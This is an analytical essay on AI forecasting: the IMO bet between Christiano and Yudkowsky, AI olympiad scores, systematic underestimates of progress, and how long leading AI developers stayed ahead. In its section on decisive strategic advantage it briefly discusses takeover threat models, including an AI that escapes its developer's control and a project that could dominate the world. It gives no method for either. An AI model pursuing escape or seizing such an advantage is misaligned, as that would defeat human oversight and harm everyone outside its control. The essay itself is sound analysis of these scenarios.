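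Google used a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. Luong and Lockhart (2025) say in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the company gave the model extra training on proofs and other long problems, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general advice on how to approach the IMO.

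*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes statements from OpenAI's researchers, who said they had done very little work specific to the contest. They credited new general training methods and a model that could reason for hours. The model had no internet access or other tools.

The methods matter more to the takeoff debate than the medal. Reinforcement learning had worked best on answers that a computer could check, whereas a proof in ordinary language can run for pages and take an expert hours to mark. If OpenAI described its methods accurately, the newer training could improve models on work that is hard to check. The main doubt about the breadth of the 2024 acceleration was whether it extended to such work.

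The best students still outscored AI. *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that five of the 641 contestants had perfect scores and another 45 scored 35, the same as the two models.

### Disputes over the announcement and the grading

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google followed on Monday. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, said the companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed to wait until 28 July, and accused OpenAI of putting publicity ahead of the students. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI hadn't joined the official assessment, so it may not have known what the others had agreed. Google said it had permission to publish early. Harmonic, a start-up whose formal system solved the same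 five problems, planned its own announcement for the 28th.

The grading matters more to the bet. IMO coordinators, the contest's official markers, graded Google's proofs. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who had to agree on every score. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a coordinator complains that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked for marks on the spot. Coordinators normally consult a confidential marking scheme and one another before settling a score.

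This is a fair complaint about procedure, but it gives little reason to doubt the answers. Both companies published their proofs, and readers who worked through some of them found complete solutions, although OpenAI's were written in an odd, clipped style.

Nobody outside the companies checked how the models produced the proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that the organisation could not validate the methods and did not know how much computing power the companies had used or whether anyone had helped the models. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why such details matter. Students who might miss a bronze medal under normal rules could reliably win gold if their team leader let all six work together, submitted only their best answers, and quietly withdrew if they had no good ones.

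Christiano's terms ruled out some of these practices, such as reporting the best of many separate attempts. But he had also said he would give companies the benefit of the doubt if they published within a week of the contest, as both companies did.

### How hard the problems were

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed almost nothing new about what AI could do. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates "brutal" problems at 50.

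| 2025 problem | Field | Difficulty | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Since 2000, only one earlier IMO had five of its six problems rated 25 or less, and only two earlier problems had been rated 50. Chen helped to mark problem 3, which is normally one of the two hardest. In his account of the contest, *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), he recalls solving it in about an hour before breakfast. He usually counts himself lucky to solve such a problem within four and a half hours.

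AI had already solved harder problems than any of these five. AlphaProof solved problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, rated 40 for difficulty, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The 2025 IMO results therefore did not raise the difficulty of the hardest IMO problem that any AI had solved.

That is a good reason not to treat the medals as proof of a jump, but it isn't evidence against one. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so a model that could barely solve a problem rated 25 and a model that could solve one rated 45 would both have scored 35 points.

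Scores from models already available to the public better show the size of the step. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems appear, so that the answers can't be in their training data. The best models it tested got slightly less than 40% on the 2025 IMO, or about 17 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among those released before the contest. Over four attempts, it solved problem 3 and earned much of the credit on problems 4 and 5, where the graders considered its remaining errors fairly minor. For each attempt, the model chose among 32 candidate answers by judging a tournament between them.

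No public model solved problem 1, which was the easiest for people. It concerns lines that cover a triangle of points, and a person can see that removing the points along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution makes this step in one sentence, while the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra.

Soon after the contest, two outside researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve all five problems using an elaborate procedure and some hints, such as a suggestion to try induction on problem 1. This result is weaker evidence than the official ones because the researchers chose their prompts after seeing the problems. It still suggests that the public model already had most of the necessary ability but could not use it reliably without help.

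Epoch AI also considers reliability the real achievement of July 2025, since both experimental models produced five complete proofs with no logical gaps. Improving a model's reliability on each problem has a larger effect on its chance of solving all five. A model with a 60% chance of solving each problem would solve all five only 8% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would do so 59% of the time. The public models and the gold-medal models could therefore be much closer in underlying ability than the scores of 17 and 35 points suggest.

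The result also fits the trend in METR's time horizon. Contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem, and METR estimated the horizon of o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, at about two hours. METR measures mostly software tasks, so the match could be a coincidence. A mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* nevertheless thought models had become able to solve problems of this length just when expected.

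### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, both scored 42 out of 42. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. RedNote said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and that nobody had helped the model. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) adds in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of the three models in its family.

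Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported perfect scores for all of them. A gold-medal score had also become very cheap. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding software company Cline, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above that year's gold cutoff, at a cost of 12 cents.

The best AI score rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, a gain of one problem each year. These equal gains are weak evidence of steady progress because the contests weren't equally hard. The gold cutoffs were 29, 35 and 29, so AI was one point short in 2024, at the cutoff in 2025 and 13 points above it in 2026. By that measure, the larger gain came in 2026, a year after the celebrated gold medals, though even a perfect score in 2025 would have been only 7 points above the cutoff.

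### Scoring the bet

Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the prediction market paid out. Under the bet's rule, the hardest problem of 2025 was problem 6, which neither model solved, so the event to which he had given a 4% chance did not happen. Yudkowsky had not given his own probability for it, so the outcome doesn't count for or against either man.

Christiano had proposed to score the gold question in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of whoever gave the outcome more probability. For a gold medal the score is

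log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

and if no AI had won gold it would have been

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano

or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. A miss would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1, because both men expected one.

The bet was unlikely to settle much. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he could expect to gain only 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), so it would take about twenty such bets to gain one bit on average. A commenter on the original post thought 2 to 1 was far too strong, since neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested something closer to 1.05 to 1. Christiano largely agreed and moved the 2-to-1 calculation into a footnote.

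He had also said in advance that the result would reveal little about the main dispute. AI olympiad scores showed almost no trend to extrapolate. Theorem proving was not a crowded field, so a surprise there wouldn't contradict his view that progress is continuous in crowded ones. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

This fits poorly with his plan to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That change corresponds to 1.2 bits of evidence, more than the bet itself provides. He explained that a gold medal would suggest takeoff was "limited by sociological facts and engineering effort" rather than by the steady scaling of machine learning. If a problem had gone unsolved mainly because nobody had tried, one determined project might suddenly get far ahead.

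AlphaProof fits that description well, but it won silver. The systems that won gold were general language models. They came ten months after the first reasoning models, from two companies that said they had used different methods, which looks more like continuing improvement in a crowded field. One part of OpenAI's account points the other way, since Brown said a small team had succeeded with a research idea few people believed in.

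Christiano had also written that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and never solved the hardest problem. That is what happened, so by his own terms the full move to 50% would be too large. The result is better evidence that he had underestimated the pace of AI mathematics. He had already acknowledged this before the 2025 contest, when he put public progress over the previous four years near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

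## Faster than forecast is not the same as discontinuous

Christiano had plenty of company in underestimating AI mathematics. Most forecasts since 2021 have been too slow, and people sometimes treat the surprise as proof that AI progress is discontinuous. But a forecast error compares a result with what somebody expected, while a discontinuity compares it with the earlier trend. Simple arithmetic connects them:

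result − forecast = (result − trend) + (trend − forecast)

Here "trend" means the score that earlier progress implied for the date of the result. Only the gap between the result and the trend counts towards a discontinuity. A forecast can be far from the trend even when progress is steady, so a result can surprise people without being a jump. People can also correctly forecast a jump.

| | Close to the earlier trend | Far above the earlier trend |
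|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast | GPT-4 on MMLU, 2023 | The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 |
| Far above the forecast | METR's 80% time horizon, 2026 | The MATH benchmark, 2022 |

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, which *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) places at the 66th percentile of a forecast that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, made eight months before the model's release. GPT-4 was also slightly below the earlier trend in general ability.

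The ship Great Eastern took years to build beside the Thames, so Londoners could have predicted its record size. AI has no clean example of such a predictable jump. The closest is FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% in one step. Forecasters predicted the score at the end of the following year almost exactly, but many of them had already seen o3's result.

The time horizon is the opposite case. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models got there in April. The 80% horizon had been about 15 minutes in February 2025, so the forecasters had in effect assumed a doubling every six months. It actually doubled 3.6 times in fourteen months, or about once every four months, which is nearly the same pace METR had already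 measured for models released since 2023.

Progress can also fall short of a forecast without any break in the trend. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group started a contest to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks up to 2025. Entrants used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students.

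| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been accurate and the errors independent, two or more misses out of four would have happened only about 5% of the time. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the miss, because he had also paid an experienced forecasting team about $2,500 to predict the score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

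MATH scores also jumped when Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50% in one step. Converting this jump into years of progress at the previous rate is almost meaningless, because the best score had barely moved since MATH appeared in early 2021, and dividing by a rate near zero gives an enormous number. The contest's entrants had expected gains of 5.8 points a year, and at that rate Minerva was about six and a half years early. But researchers had tried very few models on MATH by then, and Christiano's theory allows jumps in neglected fields like this one.

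The next year's forecasts were much better. Steinhardt made his own for June 2023, and the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. But Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt pointed out that combining two existing models' strengths should give about 74%.

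Steinhardt had also listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, and most of them materialised. He attributes about 8 of the 18 points gained to training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest to a larger, better-trained model. Two good forecasts are a small sample, but they suggest that much of the first year's surprise arose because forecasters had almost no record to work with.

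### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in 2022 from 169 people, some specialists and others superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses "superforecaster" to mean someone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's tournament, or who did very well on the website Good Judgment Open.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

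| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists' figure for IMO gold almost matches the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

Steinhardt found that many superforecasters had not anticipated Minerva. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts in the second round, after Minerva's result, but the specialists' median was then 80%.

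Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For instance, the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the specialists' was 60 times. Their caution about AI therefore did not reflect a general habit of underestimating technology.

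Individual forecasters did no better, on average, than a simple program that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* says the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 usable responses. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior, with 73% reporting some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

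| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

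These respondents forecast benchmark results much more accurately than the first Hypermind entrants had, but they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI.

The revenue error had two parts. The survey's starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion a year by December. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024. The trend therefore implied about $20.5 billion for the end of 2025. Since revenue grows by multiplication, the arithmetic uses ratios instead of differences:

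30.4 ÷ 16 = (30.4 ÷ 20.5) × (20.5 ÷ 16)

1.9 = 1.48 × 1.28

The forecast was below the trend by a factor of 1.28, and revenue then beat the trend by a factor of 1.48, so the forecast was too low by almost a factor of two. At 3.2-fold growth a year, revenue takes about four months to rise by a factor of 1.48, so after a year of faster growth the companies were only about four months ahead of the trend.

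### Todd's review of his own forecasts

Todd made formal forecasts in August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also includes leading AI researchers, economists and policy experts. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

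Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, but he didn't use available information that would have improved his FrontierMath forecast. The AI Digest respondents had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025, months before he predicted 32% for a year later.

The largest forecasting error in Todd's review concerns original mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

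Some of his other forecasts held up. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which looked on track in October. His forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading companies might turn out too high. He found that AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and they were usually off by a year or less.

### Why most errors ran the same way

Forecasters have little data on how scores on a new test will change. The paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that better algorithms would be necessary. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted low scores for years.

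S-shaped score curves make forecasting harder. Todd admits he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a model needs about 11 more ECI points to go from 1% to 9%, and about 12 to go from 7% to 50%. The first rise looks negligible on a chart, so a forecaster who extends it in a straight line will badly underestimate later scores. Near the top, where the curve flattens, the same method can overestimate them. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly to about 90% because the scores were on the steep part of the curve.

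Forecasters also underestimated spending. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Some participants had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, and the specialists lowered their estimates after discussing them with the superforecasters. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* largely ignores the tournament's spending forecasts as too inaccurate. In the model it examines, different assumptions about spending growth explain more of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive than any other input the paper could compare.

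Finally, some forecasters knew about a trend but didn't apply it. Epoch AI read the explanations of several dozen AI Digest respondents. On Cybench, people tended to say the tasks looked hard, without extrapolating from existing scores. Others assumed companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators.

Forecasters haven't underestimated AI progress in every area. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics, although they underestimated it in language models. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) pooled a wider set of questions about AI and found no evidence of bias in either direction. The large underestimates are concentrated in language models, mathematics, programming and revenue, which are also the areas where companies have invested most.

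### What surprise is evidence for

Repeated surprises are good evidence that forecasters' error bars were too narrow. They also count against the theories behind the slowest forecasts. Someone who expected AI to need thirty years to solve a famous open problem should now expect AI to do other difficult intellectual work sooner too.

Benchmark results are weaker evidence about when AI will surpass people at everything, because that also depends on abilities that benchmarks don't measure. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected this by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. Participants' accuracy in the 2022 tournament likewise had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

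Surprise is evidence of a discontinuity only if the result would also have surprised someone who followed the trend. Suppose that 70% of results surprise a forecaster who ignores trends, whether progress is smooth or full of jumps. Each surprise then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for either kind of progress. If 10% of results would surprise a careful trend-follower under smooth progress and 40% would under frequent jumps, each of those surprises favours jumps by 4 to 1.

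Few of the well-known forecasting misses pass this test. Minerva's score on MATH does, though the earlier trend rested on very little data, and the 2026 time horizon does not. Revenue in 2025 would have somewhat surprised someone extrapolating the trend, but it suggests faster growth rather than a jump. IMO gold is hard to classify because there was so little earlier progress to extrapolate.

People who expect sudden gains can reply that this distinction is little comfort in practice. A trend is a useful warning only if someone can identify it beforehand, and a curve that looks smooth in retrospect may have been one of several plausible curves at the time.

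FrontierMath shows how much a forecast made at the end of 2025 could depend on its starting point. Since scores flatten near 100%, a sensible forecaster would extend the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which rises in a straight line when scores follow an S-curve. Extending the rise from o3's 24% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later gave about 55% by September 2026. Starting a month earlier, from the 2% that models scored before o3, gave about 88%. Both starting points were defensible. The actual score was 94%.

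Whether a result counts as a jump can depend on the measure. According to Todd, outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026. Anthropic's own version, which probably includes more programming and agent tasks, showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought it would take one or two more strong models to tell a new trend from a single unusual release.

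The reply is right that a trend nobody trusts can leave people as unprepared as a real jump would. But forecasters can learn to use a neglected trend, as Steinhardt did within a year, whereas practice wouldn't help them extrapolate to a jump from data that showed no sign of it. Learning can still be slow. In early 2025 Todd wasn't sure the faster pace of general progress would last, so he often set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year, about twenty months after the faster trend began, by Epoch AI's best estimate.

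## How long leaders stayed ahead, and what that says about decisive advantage

AI progress sped up in 2024, yet the best models began to lose first place sooner. One of the main worries in the takeoff debate is that a developer, or an AI that has escaped its developer's control, might get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) and linked it to the speed of takeoff, so the record of who led, and for how long, partly tests his argument.

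### Leads and the length of takeoff

Bostrom compared the leading project's head start with the length of takeoff, the time AI would need to get from human level to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none of them may ever be far ahead.

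To estimate typical head starts, he looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country was 49 months behind the first on the fission bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on the first satellite, 1 on the first person in space, 4 on the intercontinental missile and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Half of these gaps were four months or less.

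A takeoff of about a year might or might not give the leader a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead. An AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to become strongly superintelligent. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months away from doing most of the work of improving itself. A six-month lead can therefore be decisive in a twelve-month takeoff, because most of the gain comes at the end.

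Christiano thought that in a slow takeoff even a 12-month lead would be hard to obtain. He had commented on Bostrom's argument in an online reading group, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), where he agreed that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. When the group discussed a hypothetical team with a $1 billion budget that became 10,000 times as productive, Christiano pointed out that its output would still be a modest fraction of the world's. He also thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing everyone else's.

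The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had grown to about $30 billion a year by the end of 2025. Reaching the same $10 trillion from there would take a 330-fold increase, which is still enormous but much smaller than the one Christiano was considering.

### Leads since 2023

By Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 was the best released model for about a year, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest run, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That count runs to July 2026, when Bogaart and colleagues announced the finding.

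Neither a long lead nor a large jump in ability is good evidence of the other. GPT-4 held first place for a year, and The Decoder calls it an outlier at launch, but its general ability was slightly below the earlier trend. Its long lead was therefore probably due more to slow competitors than to a jump.

The next table adds two groups of followers. Open-weight models are models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

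| Leader | Follower | Period | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Any other model | From March 2023 | About a year |
| o1 | Any other model | From December 2024 | A little over 3 months |
| Typical top model | Any other model | February 2024 to July 2026 | 7 weeks (median) |
| Best US model | Best Chinese model | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Late 2025 | About 3 months |
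| Best closed model | Best open-weight model | First half of 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best closed model | Best open-weight model | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Best closed model | Best open-weight model, in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The December figure comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis instead of the ECI. The fall from four months to three could therefore be due to the change of measure. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity is about twice as long, and hacking has more military value than most skills in a general index.

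The seven-week median also understates how long companies led, because it counts each model separately, even when a company replaces its own leading model. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to at least mid-June 2026 with four successive models, from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. An earlier edition of the scores put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead for two weeks in that period.

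But OpenAI's margin was often tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro was five points ahead of the best rival when it came out in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut that to 0.3 points within seven weeks. OpenAI stayed in front for half a year by releasing new models often, while at least one competitor remained close behind.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

The first reasoning models gave one company a good opportunity to pull ahead. The new training probably improved performance more than tripling compute would have. OpenAI kept the details secret and showed o1's users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

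DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview and o1-mini. On the ECI, R1 was three points above o1-mini and three points below the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. R1 used about a fifth as much training compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. DeepSeek published the model's parameters and an account of its method, so other developers could copy what OpenAI had kept private.

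Catching up with o1 itself took longer. An updated R1 came within a point of it in May 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it in July, more than seven months after o1's release. Google, the best US competitor, was much faster, passing o1 in March with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This case supports Christiano's view of leads, even though reasoning training was a bigger advance than he had expected from any one idea. It gave OpenAI a real advantage, but others had a working version within months. OpenAI had said publicly that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so competitors knew which method to try. Bostrom had anticipated this, observing that proof that an invention is possible encourages others to develop it.

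### What a few months are worth

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a balance of power, because a lead that is short in calendar time can still be large in ability if progress is fast enough. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. But he argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, a single ironclad steamship could have beaten an entire fleet of the ships it replaced.

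If a lead of 30 years was enough then, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years might be enough during an AI takeoff. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more, even in a gradual takeoff. Here is how the measured leads compare with his 30 years:

| Lead | How much faster than the Industrial Revolution progress must be |
|---|---|
| 1 year (GPT-4) | 30 times |
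| 7 months (US over China) | 51 times |
| 4 months (closed over open-weight models) | 90 times |
| 7 weeks (typical top model) | 223 times |

The typical top model's lead falls well short of 30 years even at the highest multiplier in Kokotajlo's range, while the average US lead over China would be long enough in the faster half of the range. The 30-year threshold is a guess based on a few military examples. Kokotajlo also overestimated one lead, equating six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution when his own multipliers give 5 to 50.

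Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead and its competitor learns 10 new ideas a year, so the lead is three years. Progress then becomes ten times as fast, but 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that everyone can use. In a year the leader gains 90 public ideas and 10 of its own, while the competitor gains the same 90 plus 9 of its own. The leader is now 31 ideas ahead, but the competitor can learn that many in less than four months.

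He compares this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If the cars are identical and one starts three seconds earlier, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time gap shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, because the lead of a leader that produces only a small share of general progress will shrink automatically.

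The same distinction applies to the ECI:

lead in points = lead in years × points gained per year

At 15 points a year, a four-month lead is a gap of 5 points. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would be a gap of 50 points, slightly more than the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. This assumes the lead stays four months long, which it would if each developer's progress sped up once its AI reached a certain level of ability. That might happen if the developer's own AI caused the speedup. The table gives scores relative to that level.

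| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | −2.5 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

If both developers sped up on the same day instead, perhaps because they could buy the same AI tools, the gap would stay at 5 points, and the follower could cover it in 12 days at the new pace. Today's four-month lead could therefore become a gap in ability ten times as large, or it could shrink to a tenth of its length in time. We can't tell from the past record which would happen, because the best developers have so far sped up at roughly the same time.

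Even at the present pace, a lead in months doesn't convert exactly to a lead in points. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026 but 8 points behind, which is more than six months of progress at 15 points a year. One possible reason is that the lag in months measures how long followers took to match an earlier model, while the gap in points also grows between followers' releases.

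### Why the measured leads could be misleading

**Unreleased models.** A leader may have a better model than any it has released. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had already announced o3, whose released version scored 147.1, more than 7 points above R1, or about half a year of progress. In Epoch AI's scores, the first Chinese model to pass o3 was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release but thirteen after its announcement. Counting from release dates therefore leaves out four months of the lead. Other leading companies also test models before releasing them, so the delays partly cancel in comparisons of OpenAI with Google or Anthropic. They cancel less in comparisons with a follower that releases its models sooner.

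A follower can train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying o1's reasoning but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text from OpenAI's models. If followers depend on distillation, they might fall behind as soon as the leader stops selling access. The counterargument is that R1's largest gain over V3 came from reinforcement learning. Followers also benefit from published research and from employees who change jobs. Distillation probably shortens leads, but nobody has measured by how much.

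On a nearly saturated test with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 95% to 98% takes 4.5 ECI points, or nearly four months of progress. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5.5 Pro's score at 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, so the model could be much stronger than its score suggests. But its closest rival, Claude Fable 5, has almost the same interval. The shortage of hard tests makes both scores uncertain in the same direction, so it is no particular reason to think that one model is far ahead. Epoch AI also keeps adding harder tests. Bogaart and colleagues report that the best model scored only 56% on MirrorCode, in which models can spend weeks rebuilding real programs.

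A developer with ten times as many chips as a rival can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, which makes it more powerful. *Decisive Economic Advantage* makes this point about DeepSeek, whose efficient methods narrowed the gap in AI ability but did not close the gap in infrastructure. The paper models competition in AI ability, in the use of AI across the economy and in computing power. It argues that a country could keep extending its lead in use and computing power after others had caught up in ability.

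One reply to this objection is that data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so competitors and governments would have time to respond. This is a better reply than pointing to short leads on benchmarks, which don't answer the objection. More computing power also doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher.

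All the leads in the table come from a period when developers sold access to their best models. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to stop sharing their discoveries as progress sped up, while still using everyone else's published research. He thought they could rely on funding from investors or governments for about five years, and that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with the technology. After finding his mistake, he still thought keeping discoveries private would help leaders, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of their leads.

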